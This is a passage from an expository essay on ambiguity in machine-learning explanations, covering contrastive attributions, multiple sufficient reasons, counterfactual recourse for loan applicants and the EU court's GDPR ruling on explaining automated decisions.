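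In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) apply van Fraassen's theory to AI. They note that Miller's 2019 survey, which brought this philosophical work to AI researchers, also emphasises contrastive explanation.

Not all philosophers accept that explanations are contrastive. Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, recognises plain why-questions as well as contrastive ones. On this view, someone who asks why a model said "barking" may just want to know what led to that output. According to Naik and Turán, John Worrall argued that the contrastive approach does not suit scientific explanation, and Lipton replied to him. Temple (1988), in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, argues that the contrastive and plain readings, properly understood, are equivalent, and that "P rather than Q" means "P and not Q". Lipton rejected this too.

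The language-model example supports Lipton here. A model that outputs "barking" has not output "crying" or "walking", so "barking and not crying" is true exactly when "barking and not walking" is. Yet the explanations of the two contrasts cite different words. The example doesn't show that every explanation needs a foil, since a developer could reasonably ask for all the contributions to "barking", although the list might be long.

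Another objection, made by Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon in 1987, is that van Fraassen does not restrict the relevance relation, so almost anything could count as an answer. Naik and Turán respond that in AI the user can supply the relation. A chemist, for instance, might want an explanation that identifies part of a molecule, and the designer would then build a tool to find that part. This makes the theory usable, but the user must decide what counts as a good reason.

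The choice of attribution method raises the same issue. With identical foils, Yin and Neubig's score for the "themselves" test was 0.68 for contrastive gradient norm, 0.86 for gradient times input and 0.95 for erasure. Specifying the foil does not determine what counts as a word's contribution to the model's choice.

### Explaining a B+ against an A−

"Why is this conductor warped?" can mean "rather than straight", which contrasts two outcomes, or "rather than the conductor next to it", which contrasts two objects. Pliatsika draws this distinction with the example of a student who received a B+. Comparing the student with others who received an A− changes the comparison group, while explaining the outcome "A− or not" instead of the grade itself changes the output being explained.

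Suppose an essay's score is the sum of its points for content and style. A score of 6 earns a B, 7 a B+, 8 an A− and 9 an A. Our student has 4 points for content and 3 for style. The table gives the Shapley values for two comparison students and two outputs. The second output is 1 for an A− and 0 for any other grade.

| Compared with | Total score: content, style | "A− or not": content, style |
|---|---|---|
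| A student with an A− (content 3, style 5) | +1, −2 | −½, −½ |
| A student with a B (content 2, style 4) | +2, −1 | +½, −½ |

Our student's content is better than the A− student's. This raises the total score but counts against an A−, because our student's content combined with the other's style gives 9 points, which is an A. Someone who asks "why not an A−?" probably doesn't want to count an A as a failure, so "A− or better" may be the outcome to explain.

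"A− or not" also differs from "B+ rather than A−", because a B+ and a failing grade both count as "not A−". Subtracting logits avoids this by comparing the target directly with the foil.

Explaining a language model's next word also involves both choices. Integrated gradients can explain why a model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", but the method still needs a baseline input, such as all-zero embeddings.

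### When nobody states a foil

An explanation without a stated foil can still contain implicit ones. Instead of the logit, many tools explain the logarithm of the target's probability. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out that the slope of this quantity is the slope of the target's logit minus a probability-weighted average over the whole vocabulary:

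slope of log p(target) = Σⱼ pⱼ · [slope of q(target) − slope of q(j)]

The sum runs over every token j, and pⱼ is that token's probability. Gradient times input on the log-probability is therefore an average of contrastive explanations, weighted by each foil's probability. In the "barking" example, suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for "barking", 0.4 for "walking" and 0.1 for "crying". "Stop" then gets an attribution of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and "dog" gets 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If "walking" and "crying" swap probabilities, the two attributions swap as well. The model's probabilities thus determine which contrast dominates, regardless of which one the user had in mind.

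Nguyen used integrated gradients to explain a small open model's answers to 120 factual questions, first explaining the logit and then the log-probability. The two rankings of the prompt's tokens had a correlation of 0.57, and on average they shared three of their top five tokens. Users who don't know which quantity their tool explains could therefore draw different conclusions about the same answer.

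Even after choosing a foil, the analyst must decide whether the model's own earlier words can receive credit. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". An explanation of "noir" may give most of the credit to "Le chien est", although the word's meaning comes from "black" in the prompt. In Nguyen's experiment, the model's own words received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. Keeping those words fixed and dividing the credit among only the prompt's tokens also changed how the prompt's tokens ranked, with a correlation of 0.63 between the two rankings. A foil such as "blanc" might reduce the problem, because "Le chien est" supports both colours.

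A tool could use the second most likely token as a default foil. But if that token is "yelping", the explanation may assign little importance to "dog", because "dog" supports both words. Asking the user for a foil is better when possible, although Naik and Turán report Miller's warning that people may struggle to state the contrast they have in mind. Choosing from a short menu of kinds of foil, such as another verb form or another animal sound, might be easier. Such a menu would not be enough for someone who asks why a model, after several paragraphs of reasoning, recommended one treatment over another, because the choice may not depend on any single token. Tan and colleagues suggest extending the method to contrasts between phrases or steps of reasoning.

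## One image, several sufficient reasons

An image classifier may need only a small part of a photograph to reach its label, and several different parts may each be enough. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) presents a tool that searches for small regions that still get the classifier's original top label when a single colour covers the rest of the image. With VGG19, an older image classifier, the tool found at least two non-overlapping regions in 96% of 3,923 photographs.

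In the earlier examples, explanations conflicted because the question left out a comparison group or a foil. Here the question specifies the network, the image, the label and the masking colour, but each region is still a correct answer.

The tool first estimates how much each pixel matters to the label. It then uncovers a circular patch at a random position, and enlarges or moves the patch until the network returns the original label. After removing unneeded pixels, it selects regions that do not overlap. The whole process takes about 15 seconds per image. The search is approximate and can miss regions, so the true share of images with several sufficient regions may be higher.

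Finding more than one region can expose errors. The network ResNet50 labelled one photograph "tennis racket", and the tool found three regions that were each enough for this label. Two included part of the racket and had a confidence of about 0.23. The third showed part of the player's shorts and had a slightly higher confidence, 0.25. A developer who saw only one of the racket regions would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

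The share of photographs with at least two separate regions depends on the network and on whether a region must also preserve the network's confidence. The table gives these shares.

| Network | Region keeps the label | Region keeps the label and at least 90% of the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 98% | 13% |
| ResNet50 | 92% | 48% |
| ViT | 31% | 5% |

ConvNeXt can usually classify a photograph from a few pixels but needs many more to do so with high confidence. A user therefore has to decide whether to explain the label or the confidence. Even when a region must be sufficient for high confidence, nearly half of the photographs have several such regions for ResNet50.

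These regions are also weaker than strict sufficient reasons, which hold whatever values the other features take. In an example from Kelly and Chockler (2025), *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, ResNet50 labels a whole photograph "ladybug" and gives the same label to a small region of it when everything else is masked. Uncovering a few more pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt, so the region is not sufficient in all surroundings. A strict sufficient reason would have to preserve the label in any surroundings, including a large picture of a dog, so it would probably cover much more of the image.

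### "Or" and "and"

A single output can also have several correct strict sufficient reasons. For example, suppose a model takes two yes-or-no features, both equal to 1, and outputs 1.

| Model | Minimal sufficient reasons | Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | {a} and {b} | (½, ½) |
| a and b | {a, b} | (½, ½) |

When features a and b are both 1 and the model is "a or b", fixing a at 1 guarantees the output whatever b is, and fixing b at 1 does the same, so each feature is a sufficient reason by itself. Asking for the shortest reason does not decide between them, because both have one feature. If the model is "a and b", neither feature guarantees the output alone, so the only sufficient reason is the pair.

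The two models have the same Shapley values, but the number of reasons distinguishes them. A tool that returned only {a} for "a or b" would be correct, but a reader might wrongly infer that changing a would change the output.

A common way to find a minimal reason is to start with all the features and go through them one at a time, dropping each one if the remaining features are still sufficient. For "a or b", trying a first leaves {b}, and trying b first leaves {a}. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) note in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that the result is very sensitive to the order in which features are tried. A program that always uses the same order will return the same reason every time, which could make that reason look like the only one.

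### How many reasons there can be

Chockler and colleagues describe a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green. If the whole image is green, any half of the pixels is a minimal sufficient reason. With 10 pixels, there are 252 such reasons, and with 20 there are 184,756.

A prediction by a model with n yes-or-no features can have at most as many minimal sufficient reasons as there are subsets of n/2 features, rounded down if n is odd. This limit follows from Sperner's theorem, a result in combinatorics, because no minimal reason can contain another. Bassan and colleagues show that the number of minimal reasons grows in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n in the worst case, even if one counts only the shortest ones.

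They also prove that a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason. A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the output for every input. First, if S₁ and S₂ are both global sufficient reasons, so is the set of features they share. To see why, if two inputs x and z agree on the shared features, then a third input w can copy x on S₁ and z on S₂. The model must give w the same output as x, because they agree on S₁, and the same output as z, because they agree on S₂. So x and z have the same output, which means the shared features are sufficient. Two different minimal sets therefore can't exist, because the features they share would form a smaller sufficient set.

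This unique answer is less informative about the individual case. The global reason is {a, b} for both "a or b" and "a and b". For the college that admitted Greg, it consists of all four features, including high grades, which Greg didn't have. It lists every feature that can affect a decision, which is useful for checking whether a model ever uses a protected characteristic, but it doesn't explain why Greg got in.

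### Leaving out unrealistic inputs

A strict sufficient reason must hold even for inputs that never occur. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that sorts small images into the digits 0 and 1. A set of pixels might distinguish every 0 from every 1 but fail the strict test because the tree outputs 1 for a picture of a cat that contains the same pixels.

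Their remedy is a context indicator π, a second classifier that outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for all others. A set S is then sufficient if every input z satisfies

π(x_S; z_rest) = 1 → f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x)

where (x_S; z_rest) takes the features in S from x and the others from z. Unrealistic combinations no longer count against S.

This restriction can reduce the number of reasons. Suppose the college lets people take its exam only if they have applied before, have high grades or have work experience. Passing the exam then guarantees admission, so Greg's two reasons both shrink to "passed the exam".

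Added context can also increase the number of minimal sufficient reasons. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who have a job (a) and a payslip (b), so that {a, b} is the only minimal reason. If we know that everyone with a job has a payslip and nobody else does, the only realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Fixing either feature at 1 then guarantees that the other is 1, so {a} and {b} are each sufficient, and there are two minimal reasons instead of one.

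Neither new reason shows that the model checks both features. The models "a and b", "a or b" and "a alone" now have the same minimal reasons, because they agree on every realistic input. Conditional filling-in had the same drawback in the hiring example.

Global reasons are also no longer always unique. The uniqueness proof combined two inputs into a third, which may be unrealistic. If a and b always agree among realistic applicants, {a} and {b} each determine the output of "a and b" for all of them, although the two sets share no feature.

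How much the restriction matters depends on the data. Chockler and colleagues argue that covering part of a photograph gives another valid image, because hiding a cat's ear does not change the pixels that show its eye. They accept that for tabular data this independence is only an approximation and might lead to inaccurate results. Someone also has to build the context indicator, and in practice it only approximates the set of realistic inputs.

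### A high probability instead of a guarantee

One can also relax the guarantee by accepting a set that preserves the prediction with high probability. *Anchors*, for instance, requires a probability of 95%. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) tested this kind of relaxation on 50 images of handwritten digits and found that even a slight one made the explanations much simpler.

Making reasons simpler does not necessarily reduce their number. Suppose a model approves anyone who meets at least three of five conditions, and an applicant meets all five. The table assumes that each condition not included in the reason has a 50% chance of being met.

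| Required probability of approval | Minimal reasons | Number of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Any three conditions | 10 |
| 85% | Any two conditions | 10 |
| 65% | Any one condition | 5 |

Two conditions are enough for a probability of 87.5%, and one is enough for 68.75%. Lowering the requirement from 100% to 85% therefore shortens every reason to two conditions, but there are still ten reasons. The probabilities also depend on how the other conditions are distributed, so the user must again choose a rule for filling them in. Günther and colleagues prove that if one anchor is completely uninformative about a model, many are.

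Relaxing a global reason can create ambiguity. For example, if the four inputs to "a and b" are equally likely, keeping an input's value of a and redrawing b preserves the output 75% of the time, as does keeping b and redrawing a. Redrawing both preserves it 62.5% of the time. A 70% requirement therefore gives two minimal global reasons, {a} and {b}, whereas the strict requirement gives only {a, b}. *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation* (Yang, 2026) develops practical ways to compute probabilistic global reasons for decision trees and circuit-based models.

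### Requiring necessity as well

Bassan and colleagues call a feature necessary if every sufficient reason contains it or, equivalently, if changing that feature alone can change the output. Each prediction has exactly one set of necessary features, so asking for that set removes the ambiguity. In Greg's case, the only necessary feature is passing the exam. But this leaves out that he also needed an earlier application or work experience, and for "a or b" the set is empty.

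Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, instead look for a set of features that is both sufficient and necessary as a whole. Let f_S(x) be the average output when the features in S keep their values and the method draws the others from a reference distribution. They search for a small set S that minimises

α · |f(x) − f_S(x)| + (1 − α) · |f_rest(x) − f_∅(x)|

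using the absolute difference as the measure of distance. The first term is small if S alone nearly reproduces the prediction. The second is small if removing S returns the output to its average when no features are known, f_∅(x). The weight α sets how much sufficiency counts relative to necessity.

With (0, 0) as the reference, the set {a} reproduces the output of "a or b", but removing a leaves b, which keeps the output at 1. Only {a, b} makes both terms zero. The same is true for "a and b", so the combined requirement gives a single answer for each model but no longer distinguishes the two. If the user allows only one feature, {a} and {b} tie for "a or b" at any value of α.

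Even without such a limit, some models have several answers. For example, a model might output 1 when at least two of its three features equal 1, and 0 otherwise. If all three equal 1, keeping any pair is enough to hold the output at 1, and removing any pair changes it to 0. Each pair is therefore both sufficient and necessary, at least with (0, 0, 0) as the reference.

Kelly and Chockler, who apply a similar requirement to images, call such sets complete. They prove that two complete sets always overlap if uncovering more of an image never undoes the label, but overlapping sets can still differ. In one photograph of a washbasin, the network's confidence was 0.6 for the whole image, 0.04 for a sufficient region and 0.757 for a complete region. Matching the original confidence exactly took about 53% of the image on average across their tests, so an explanation that reproduces more of the network's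 behaviour may cover too much of the image to show which parts matter.

### The reader's preferences and knowledge

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, let the user rank the possible reasons. The ranking might favour reasons that have fewer conditions or are about things the user cares about. Their method, LENS, keeps every reason that meets a chosen probability of sufficiency, unless the user prefers another reason that also meets it. If Greg would rather hear about his work experience than his earlier application, LENS can return one reason. If he has no preference, it keeps both.

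LENS also reports how much of an outcome the listed reasons cover. For "a or b" with all four inputs equally likely, the output is 1 for three inputs. The reason "a = 1" covers two of them, or 67%, while "a = 1" and "b = 1" together cover all three. Readers who saw 67% beside a single reason would know that other reasons can produce the same output. A preference can shorten the explanation without hiding that it is incomplete, as long as the tool also reports coverage.

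An explanation can also depend on what its recipient already knows, and Halpern and Pearl (2008) build this into their definition in *Causes and Explanations*. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows only about his job needs to hear how asbestos causes cancer, while someone who knows only about the effects of asbestos needs to hear where he worked.

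Halpern and Pearl also describe a forest fire that starts when two arsonists each drop a match. If either match would have burned down the forest, as in the "a or b" model, each arsonist alone explains the fire. If the fire needed both matches, as in the "a and b" model, naming one arsonist would only lead people to ask who the accomplice was.

A person may not know which of the two models is true. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) considers a fire with two possible causes, lightning and a dropped match. If the person knows that either would have been enough, each is an explanation. If the person thinks the fire might have needed both, only lightning and the match together are an explanation, because lightning alone would not guarantee the fire in every situation the person considers possible. Learning that either cause was enough replaces one explanation with two, just as learning that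 jobs and payslips always go together did for the lender's model.

An explanation can also be shorter if it leaves out what the person already knows. If Greg knows that he passed the exam and how the college makes decisions, he needs to hear only about his earlier application or his work experience. But that still leaves two possible answers, and a tool can adapt to what he knows only if someone enters that information.

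### The cost of finding reasons

Even a single minimal reason can be hard to find, and the difficulty depends on the model. Bassan and colleagues compare three types of model with yes-or-no features.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient for one input | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find out whether a reason of at most k features exists for one input | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
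| Check whether a feature is necessary for one input | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Find out whether a global reason of at most k features exists | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |

The computing time for a polynomial task grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. No known method solves every NP-complete or coNP-complete problem that quickly, and computer scientists widely believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. For a neural network, finding a short reason is difficult because there are so many sets to consider and checking even one is coNP-complete. Finding a global reason avoids the first difficulty, because only one minimal set exists. Necessary features take little computation to find for all three types, since it is enough to change one feature and run the model again.

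Restricting the search to realistic inputs can make a minimal reason harder to find. For a decision tree, finding one takes polynomial time, but Amir and colleagues prove that it can become NP-hard if the context indicator is a more complex model, such as a neural network. Chockler and colleagues report that finding a second reason is no easier in the worst case than finding the first.

Practical tools therefore use approximations. Kelly and Chockler's tool takes about six seconds per image on ResNet50, but the regions it finds are not guaranteed to be minimal. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) instead train neural networks to produce a short sufficient reason with each prediction. This avoids a separate search but requires access to the training process, and it does not make the reason unique.

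### Reporting all the reasons

If several reasons are correct, a tool could report them all. Darwiche and Hirth's complete reason does this in a single statement, and in Greg's case that statement is easy to read. A list of 184,756 sets of green pixels would be too long to be useful, but "any ten of these 20 pixels" gives the same information in six words. So the readability of a full account depends on both the number of reasons and how simply someone can describe them.

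Another option is to count how often each feature appears. In Greg's two reasons, the exam appears twice, the earlier application and work experience once each, and high grades never. Chockler and colleagues mention a proposal by Biradar and colleagues to combine reasons to measure each feature's importance. This turns the set of reasons back into one feature attribution, but it loses the information about which features belong together. For example, each feature appears in half of the reasons whether they are {a, b} and {c, d} or {a, c} and {b, d}, but a and b together are sufficient only in the first case.

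Counting also requires a complete list or a fair sample of the reasons. According to Chockler and colleagues, Biradar and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP repeatedly and relied on random variation to produce different explanations. How often a region appears in such runs depends partly on how the tools search, so a region that is easy to find could appear often even if other regions are just as good.

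An overly loose definition can also fill the list with irrelevant entries. An earlier tool called SAG accepts any region for which the network gives the original label a probability that meets a threshold, even if another label ranks higher. With the threshold close to zero on ResNet50, the original label ranked first for only 2% of the regions Chockler and colleagues examined on one dataset. For one region, it ranked 831st out of 1,000.

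Chockler and colleagues cite a user study in which people valued having several explanations and felt more confident in the classification. But people can become more confident without judging better, as in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' fraud experiment. Having several reasons is most clearly useful when someone is looking for errors. In the tennis photograph, the region with the player's shorts revealed the problem, whereas a second region containing part of the racket would have added little. A tool that can show only a few reasons could therefore choose ones that differ as much as possible.

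## Advice to a refused applicant: many possible changes

A refused applicant often wants to know what to change before applying again. Researchers call such advice "recourse" and usually base it on a counterfactual explanation, a changed input that the model would approve. Most applicants have many such inputs, and which one is nearest depends on how distance is measured.

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by adding their income in thousands of dollars to twice their years in their current job, and approves scores of at least 50. One applicant earns $36,000 and has two years in her job, so she scores 40. The table gives the nearest approved input under three rules, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

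| Rule | Change in income | Change in years in job |
|---|---|---|
| Count changes in thousands of dollars and in years | +$2,000 | +4 |
| Divide each change by the feature's typical spread ($12,000 and 3 years) | +$8,000 | +1 |
| Treat years in job as unchangeable, with either measure | +$10,000 | 0 |

All three inputs score exactly 50. The first rule's result depends on the unit the lender uses to record income. If income were recorded in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, a $1,000 raise would count as a change of 1,000 instead of 1, and the nearest approved input would be almost exactly the same income with five more years in the job.

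### The context that recourse methods add

To give useful advice, a method needs to know what the applicant can do. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, write the set of inputs within a user's reach as

A(x) = {y : ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ and y ∈ C(x)}

Here δ is the largest change the user can make, and C(x) contains the inputs that satisfy any other limits. For example, people cannot change their age group at will, and their age can only increase. Some methods also require the new input to be realistic, usually by keeping it similar to cases in the training data. Other methods replace distance with a measure of how hard each change is to make.

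Causal effects are harder to include. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that an action can change several features at once, and they also use income and length of employment as their example. Our applicant could follow the advice to earn $10,000 more by taking a new job at $46,000, but her years in the job would drop to zero and she would score 46. A new job would have to pay $50,000 for her to qualify. If she stayed and got a raise of $3,000 a year, she would qualify after two years with only $6,000 more.

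*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a proposal by Karimi and colleagues that deals with this problem. Their method looks for the action that leads to approval with the least effort, rather than the nearest approved input. It works out the action's side effects using a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, which it needs in addition to the lender's model.

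### Whether a lender can know all this

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind this kind of advice:

- Each recommended change in a feature corresponds to a clear action.
- The distribution of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale.
- The advice does not need to take account of decisions in other parts of the person's life.
- The model stays the same over time, a higher value of a feature always pushes the decision in the same direction, and there are only two possible outcomes.

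A lender can check some of these. It can find out whether its model always rewards higher income, and it can promise to honour its advice for a year. But it can learn little from the spread of incomes in its data about how hard a raise is to get. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, waiting is easier. If the person needs credit now and can move to a better-paid job at once, income is the better feature to mention.

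The lender could ask applicants about their plans and preferences. Barocas and colleagues note that this would intrude on applicants' privacy in order to respect their autonomy. If the lender guesses instead, it is deciding what is best for them.

### Offering several options

Wachter and colleagues suggest that a diverse set of counterfactuals will often be more informative than the single closest one. Our applicant could learn that she needs either $10,000 more income in the same job or five more years there. She could then choose based on what she knows about her own life, so the lender would not have to estimate how hard each change would be for her. The lender would still have to decide which options to list, and it should state what has to stay the same.

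Barocas and colleagues warn that a larger and more varied set of options could eventually reveal the model. In our example, two options are enough for an applicant who knows that the model is linear. The line through the two approved inputs gives the lender's whole rule, which is that income plus twice the years in the job must reach 50. A model with hundreds of features would take many more options to reconstruct, but a company that treats its model as a trade secret still has a reason to offer only a few.

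### Why similar people can get opposite advice

Even when a method has all this context, a single recommendation can change abruptly between similar people. Fokkema and colleagues call a feature attribution robust if it varies continuously with the input, and recourse sensitive if it points towards a good enough input whenever the user can reach one. They prove that, under mild conditions, for any measure of the user's benefit that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both robust and recourse sensitive.

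One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Suppose the website requires a difference of 40 levels, and the user can change the background's brightness by up to 60 levels. If the background is 30 levels lighter than the person, the user has to lighten it, because making it dark enough would take a change of 70 levels. If it is 30 levels darker, the user has to darken it for the same reason.

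The attribution for background brightness must therefore be positive in one case and negative in the other. If it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. There, the user can't tell from the attribution whether to raise or lower the brightness, although a change of 40 levels or less would be enough.

Fokkema and colleagues also tried LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods on rejected pictures. For one picture, every method gave all the pixels the same value. Brightening or darkening every pixel equally leaves the contrast unchanged, so none of these attributions helped.

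Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse, but their advice can change abruptly between similar inputs. If one user's background is one brightness level lighter than the person and another's is one level darker, the two users get opposite advice. If the background and the person are equally bright, both changes are the same size, so specifying the distance measure still leaves two answers.

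The theorem does not apply to models whose approved inputs form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two approved inputs is also approved. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for these models the nearest approved input is unique and changes gradually as the applicant's input changes. Our lender's model has this property, so its three answers differ only because of the choice of distance and of changeable features. Adding a single squared feature to a linear model can be enough to cause the problem the theorem describes.

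Fokkema and colleagues would prioritise recourse when the two properties conflict. This seems right because advice that works is still useful to an applicant even if a similar applicant gets different advice. They also suggest, as a preliminary idea, reporting all the directions that work. This set can change gradually even when a single recommendation cannot, which is another reason to offer several options.

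### Five kinds of counterfactual

Methods can also differ in what they require a counterfactual to guarantee. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines nine properties, or axioms, that a method might have, and works out which are compatible. The compatible sets lead to five types of counterfactual.

They illustrate these with a classifier that suggests an outing for a friend. It suggests the beach on hot days. It suggests the mountains on mild days if the friend likes climbing, and on freezing days if the friend likes skiing. Otherwise, it suggests the cinema. For a mild day and a friend who likes climbing, the output is "mountain", and the table shows the answers for this case that mention only one feature.

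| Type | What it guarantees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Every input without this value gets a different output | None |
| Sceptical necessary | Replacing this value with any other, and keeping the rest, changes the output | Mild; climbing |
| Global sufficient | No input with this value gets the output "mountain" | Hot; reading |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, using only values that the present case lacks | Hot; reading |
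| Credulous sufficient | Switching to this value, and keeping the rest, changes the output | Hot; freezing; reading; skiing |

Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including those that minimise a distance, produce the credulous type, which is reliable only if everything else stays the same. For our loan applicant, "earn $46,000" is credulous advice because it fails if she changes jobs, while "earn $50,000" is sceptical advice because it works however long she has been in her job.

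Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an answer, mention only new values, and give this stronger guarantee that the output will change whatever the other features are. For example, an applicant may have a job but no payslip when the lender requires both. Getting a payslip leads to approval only if she keeps the job, so no new value guarantees approval by itself.

Choosing a type therefore makes the question clearer but can leave several answers, or none. Within the credulous type, methods still have to rank the answers, for example by distance or by the number of changed features. Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people best when they exist, because they are short. This is less convincing for loans, where income alone could be a sceptical necessary reason for a refusal only if every other income, even a lower one, led to approval.

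### Changing a decision and contesting it

A refused applicant can seek recourse, which means taking the refusal as given and looking for a way to get a different decision next time, or can contest the decision as wrong. Huang and Grote argue that one counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both purposes, because recourse needs features that people can change, while a discrimination complaint usually concerns features they cannot easily change, such as race or sex.

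Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, give the example of a woman who earns €50,000 and learns that she would have got a loan if she earned €100,000. It may also be true that she would have got the loan on her actual income if she were a man. A recourse method that treats sex as unchangeable would exclude the counterfactual about sex, which she needs for a complaint.

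Finding such evidence may take many counterfactuals. Huang and Grote describe a hiring model that would still reject a non-white woman if only her race or only her gender were different, but would accept her if she were a white man. Checking each feature separately would miss this. With n such features and one alternative value for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check. A company could also disclose only the true counterfactuals that suit it, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model.

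In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examine complaints that a decision was inaccurate. They call a refusal epistemically correct if it follows from the level of risk the lender accepts and the applicant's true probability of repayment given the chosen features. A counterfactual might show that the model would approve someone almost identical to the applicant. If the two deserve the same decision, one decision must be wrong, but it could be the other person's approval.

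LIME gives even weaker evidence. It might show that asking for a larger loan raises the predicted chance of repayment, which most people would find implausible. If they are right and LIME fits the model well enough, some predicted probability near the applicant is wrong, but every nearby decision could still be right. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that anchors, like counterfactuals, can show only that some nearby decision is wrong. Since most models make errors somewhere, a nearby error is little reason to overturn a particular refusal.

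They identify three better kinds of evidence: equally well-supported models that disagree about the applicant, incorrect data, and relevant facts the model did not use. For example, if a model flags a student's essay as cheating, the student could produce earlier drafts.

Counterfactuals are still useful for revealing incorrect data. Suppose our applicant is told, "With seven years in your job, you would have got the loan." This is advice to wait if she really has two years, but evidence of a mistake if she has seven and the lender recorded two. She can tell which applies only if she sees the data that the lender used.

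Huang and Grote are more optimistic about counterfactuals than Freiesleben and colleagues, partly because they want only enough evidence to trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing the decision, and they leave discrimination aside. A counterfactual in which only race changes could be strong grounds for a complaint, even if one about income is not.

### What the EU Court of Justice required

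In the Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people subject to such decisions request "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what this information had to include.

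The Court of Justice held that the explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their personal data the automated process used. It must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. According to the Court, the main purpose of this right is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it.

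The judgment also permits, but does not require, a counterfactual explanation. The Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell the woman how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The Court did not say which variation to report or how to measure its size, whereas US lending rules at least describe two comparison groups. All three answers in the loan example describe the kind of variation the EU test refers to, one that would have changed the result.

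The test does exclude some explanations. Dun & Bradstreet had given the woman information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. The Court said the company must explain how it reached the actual result. A company also cannot refuse to explain merely by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

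People can check the accuracy of their data under a separate part of the same GDPR article. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that the GDPR should also entitle people to test alternative inputs on the model, but the Court did not recognize such a right. A lender could therefore try to satisfy the Court's test with a counterfactual about income alone. If changing the applicant's recorded sex would also have changed the decision, that answer would do little to help the applicant contest it, which is the Court's stated purpose.

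## Naming the task: what one explanation lets a reader infer

Recourse and contesting a refusal require different information. Leake (1991) argued more generally in *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation* that a good explanation contains the information its recipient's goal requires. In his example, a company went bankrupt because of bad management and high local taxes, either of which would have been enough. A politician who wants to prevent more bankruptcies can use the explanation about taxes, since governments can lower taxes but can't control a company's managers. The explanation about management is more useful to a shareholder in a company in a low-tax state.

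Both explanations are true, like the two sufficient reasons in the "a or b" model, but the goal gives a reason to prefer one. Leake did not see listing every cause as an alternative, because a real bankruptcy depends on countless factors.

He built this idea into ACCEPTER, a program that evaluates explanations of surprising events in news stories. The user enters a goal, and the program checks whether the causes in an explanation meet the requirements for that goal. Two of the goals have these requirements:

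- To help predict similar events, a cause must make the event likely, come early enough to give warning, be unusual, and be something people can find out about.
- To help repair a fault, a cause must have produced the fault, be likely to produce it again, be repairable, and not result from another fault that would bring it back.

Given a story about a car recall, ACCEPTER accepts the explanation "the manufacturer has bad quality control" when the task is to predict defects. It rejects the same explanation when the task is to repair a car, because that requires knowing which part failed.

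Even when stating a goal leaves more than one explanation, it can make choosing between them unnecessary. In Leake's example, a police officer wants to arrest a murderer. The motive might have been jealousy or money, but the officer doesn't need to know which if both explanations identify the same person.

ACCEPTER was a small demonstration with about 20 stories and 30 explanations, and each explanation stated its causes outright. A feature attribution gives only numbers, and the reader has to infer from them how the model behaves. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for an audience and for a purpose. Under this definition, a model is explainable only if the representation is accurate, the audience can understand it, and it achieves the purpose. Labelling a table of Shapley values "for recourse" does not ensure that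 the table can serve that purpose.

### One attribution, several behaviours

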